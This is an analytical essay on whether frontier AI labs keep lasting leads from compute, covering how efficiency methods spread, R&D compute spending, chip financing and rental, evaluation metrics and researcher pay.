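Suppose one lab has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and only the larger lab knows a method that doubles efficiency. The larger lab then has 200 units of effective compute, a twentyfold lead. When the smaller lab learns the method, the lead falls to tenfold. If the smaller lab then invents another method that doubles efficiency again, the lead falls to fivefold, but it returns to tenfold once the larger lab copies that method.

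Ho doubts that poorer labs will invent methods faster. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, but richer labs can run more experiments and offer higher pay. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, OpenAI and Anthropic still pay about twice as much.

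Ho also cites economic research on how firms benefit from one another's discoveries. In one paper, when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent. An effect of that size seems unlikely to make up for having a tenth as many chips, though Ho acknowledges that market value is not the same as compute efficiency.

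However, a follower that learns what worked for the leader can skip many of the failed experiments the leader had to pay for. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows that the possible saving is large. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only 9.6 percent went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

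MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and OpenAI spent about 35 times as much in 2024. If MiniMax could have learned everything from other labs and spent the whole amount on final training runs, OpenAI would have outspent it only 3.4 to 1 on those runs. Learning from other labs could therefore, in principle, offset most of a 35-fold gap in compute spending.

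MiniMax used 22.6 percent of its research compute for final runs, and Zhipu AI used 12.3 percent. OpenAI used about 15 times as much compute as MiniMax for final runs and 18 times as much as Zhipu AI, compared with 35 and 23 times as much research compute overall. Both followers seem to have saved some compute by copying, but they still had to do a lot of their own research. Denain and Wu warn that three companies are too few to be conclusive. Without its video models, MiniMax's share for final runs would be only about 12 percent.

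### The compute needed to find and test methods

Poorer labs have a further disadvantage if discoveries require many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

Many of the methods took little compute to develop. The experiments for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, and every model in it trained on a single machine with eight chips. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 methods with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. Nine methods needed almost no calculations, though some of those required many chips at once. Researchers tested ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many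 chips, on hardware as powerful as about 50 H100s.

The compute used in these experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost no calculations. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical new method will take 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to develop, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Frontier labs could still afford that, unlike most universities.

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported in their papers. The figures leave out most failures, any later tests on larger models, post-training, and methods that closed labs kept secret. Those later tests can matter a great deal. Muon initially took little compute to develop, but Moonshot AI found one of its problems only in a trial of a model with 53 billion weights.

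A lab with few chips may also reject a good method because it doesn't help a small model. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) separates methods that work at any size from methods that help only with a lot of compute. Josephson's team tested three of the first kind on a small version of GPT-2 and found that together they helped as much as having 3.5 times the compute. The transformer, which is of the second kind, has helped large models as much as having 10 to 50 times the compute.

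Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that methods have kept improving even though few labs can do the largest training runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s, which most independent researchers can't afford. DeepSeek-V3 is evidence for both views. Josephson thinks its most important methods work best at scale, but DeepSeek made them work in a final run of 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. A lab may need a lot of compute to develop such methods, but not as much as the leader.

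Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 3,360-fold gain for a training run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, a typical scale for notable models in 2023. With 10<sup>16</sup> calculations, the gain was only about 20-fold. On average, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the gain by about 2.3. They conclude that better methods have helped large developers more than small ones. But the largest model in their own experiments had only 29 million weights, so the 3,360-fold figure is a very long extrapolation.

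The gains in this result are relative to the LSTM, which no leading lab still uses for language models, so they don't measure the gap between two labs that both use transformers. If one of those labs has a tenth of the other's compute, it needs ten times as much to catch up, not 23 times. The transformer favoured large labs because extra compute improves a transformer more than it improved an LSTM, so having more chips became a bigger advantage once every lab had the same design.

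### Companies with plenty of chips that fell behind

Google, Meta and xAI have all trailed the leaders despite having plenty of chips, which seems to contradict the third premise. In August 2026 the head of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

One reply is that these companies' AI labs have fewer chips than people assume. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, but Google DeepMind used less than a third of Google's chips. Google rents many of the others to cloud customers and uses some for services such as recommendations. Meta owned about 2.3 million, but its frontier lab used about a million, fewer than Anthropic did. SpaceXAI used the fewest of the five labs. Kan and colleagues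 report that it now sells $26 billion worth of computing a year to Anthropic and Google.

This reply works better for SpaceXAI and Meta than for Google. DeepMind probably had about a third more compute than Anthropic, and certainly far more than the Chinese labs that overtook it. Engineers there blamed the company's decision in mid-2025 to concentrate on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals worked on coding and agents. Google may have known how to build a good coding model but started too late.

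Google then recovered quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index in late October. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Gemini 4 Neon slightly higher, and it cost about 17 percent less per task. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had moved ahead again. Google's many chips did not prevent the mistake, but they probably helped the company correct it. Meta also recovered, though it needed new people as well as chips. Its score on the index rose from 18 for Llama 4 Maverick to 52 for Muse Spark a year later, according to The Decoder.

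Another reply is that a lab can need a lot of compute to lead even if compute alone isn't enough. Mertens and colleagues claim only that a lab without superior access to compute is unlikely to stay dominant. A lab that took and kept the overall lead with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be stronger evidence against that claim, but no lab has done this.

Anthropic's results are harder to explain by compute alone. It spent less than half as much on compute as OpenAI in 2025, yet its models have often ranked first in 2026. At the threefold annual rate, a lab with 40 percent of a rival's compute needs a ten-month lead in methods to match it. But OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve around a billion users, so the two labs could have been much closer in research compute, and Anthropic may have needed a smaller lead.

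### Buying and renting chips

The fourth premise would be wrong if any lab with good researchers could quickly rent the chips it lacked. Anthropic has come close to doing that. In November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans for the project. Lenders arranged much of that debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

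About $34.5 billion of the loans pays for Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from these systems, has agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5 percent on the unprotected $4.5 billion. Anthropic has also rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

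But the chips don't arrive as soon as a loan is agreed. Lenders expected to release the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages over more than a year, as the equipment was delivered. Chips are also scarce. A commentary that Mantell and Stewart summarised in June 2026 estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent that year.

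Labs have been able to grow by taking chips from other uses, since the five largest probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They can't do this indefinitely. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep adding compute a third faster than the world does, their combined share will double in two and a half years. Newcomers would then find it harder to rent enough compute to catch up. Chinese labs already face American export controls, although some rent foreign chips through the cloud or obtain smuggled ones.

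The Anthropic case also suggests that a lab can turn a brief lead in know-how into a longer lead in compute. A lab whose model is the best for a few months can win customers, and the revenue lets it order more chips. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. By the time rivals have learned the lab's methods, the extra chips may be on their way. If the lab then stays ahead because of its compute, its earlier know-how is part of the reason.

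### Lasting by which measure?

Whether a compute advantage lasts also depends on how people measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares a leader that keeps spending more on compute with a developer that has a fixed budget but benefits from better chips and shared methods. The gap eventually closes on any test with a maximum score, because both developers approach that maximum, but it can last indefinitely on a scale with no upper limit.

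Suppose a leader's model fails at 10 percent of tasks and a follower's at 20 percent. Some years later, the figures are 1 and 2 percent. The gap in success rates has shrunk from ten percentage points to one, but the follower's model still fails twice as often. A programmer who checks every result may hardly notice the difference, but a company that wants an agent to complete 100 such tasks in a row without a mistake would succeed about 37 percent of the time with the leader's model and 13 percent with the follower's.

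### What researchers' pay shows

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts the pay of the most sought-after researchers at more than $30 million a year, over ten times what most of their colleagues earn. Labs could pay this much even if compute mattered more than talent and every secret leaked within months, so such high pay doesn't show that talent gives labs a lasting advantage.

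A researcher who helps a lab use scarce chips slightly better can be worth very high pay. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A researcher who made that spending 1 percent more productive would be worth about $41 million a year, so the lab would come out ahead even if it paid them $30 million. Labs that spend more on compute can therefore afford to pay more for people who use it well.

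High pay doesn't show that these researchers are ten times as good as their colleagues either. Suppose a lab can run only ten large experiments, and the best researcher would learn something useful from three of them while a very good one would learn from two. Hiring several very good researchers instead may not make up the difference, because they might all learn the same two things. The lab would then have reason to pay a large premium for slightly better judgement, especially if hundreds of millions of people will use the resulting model.

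Labs may also be paying for secrets, such as the results of expensive experiments they haven't run themselves. These secrets lose value as they spread, while good judgement about experiments should stay valuable much longer. We can't tell from a salary how much of it pays for each. And a lab that expects an enormous reward for reaching some goal first might pay $100 million for a researcher who could put it ahead for only a few months.
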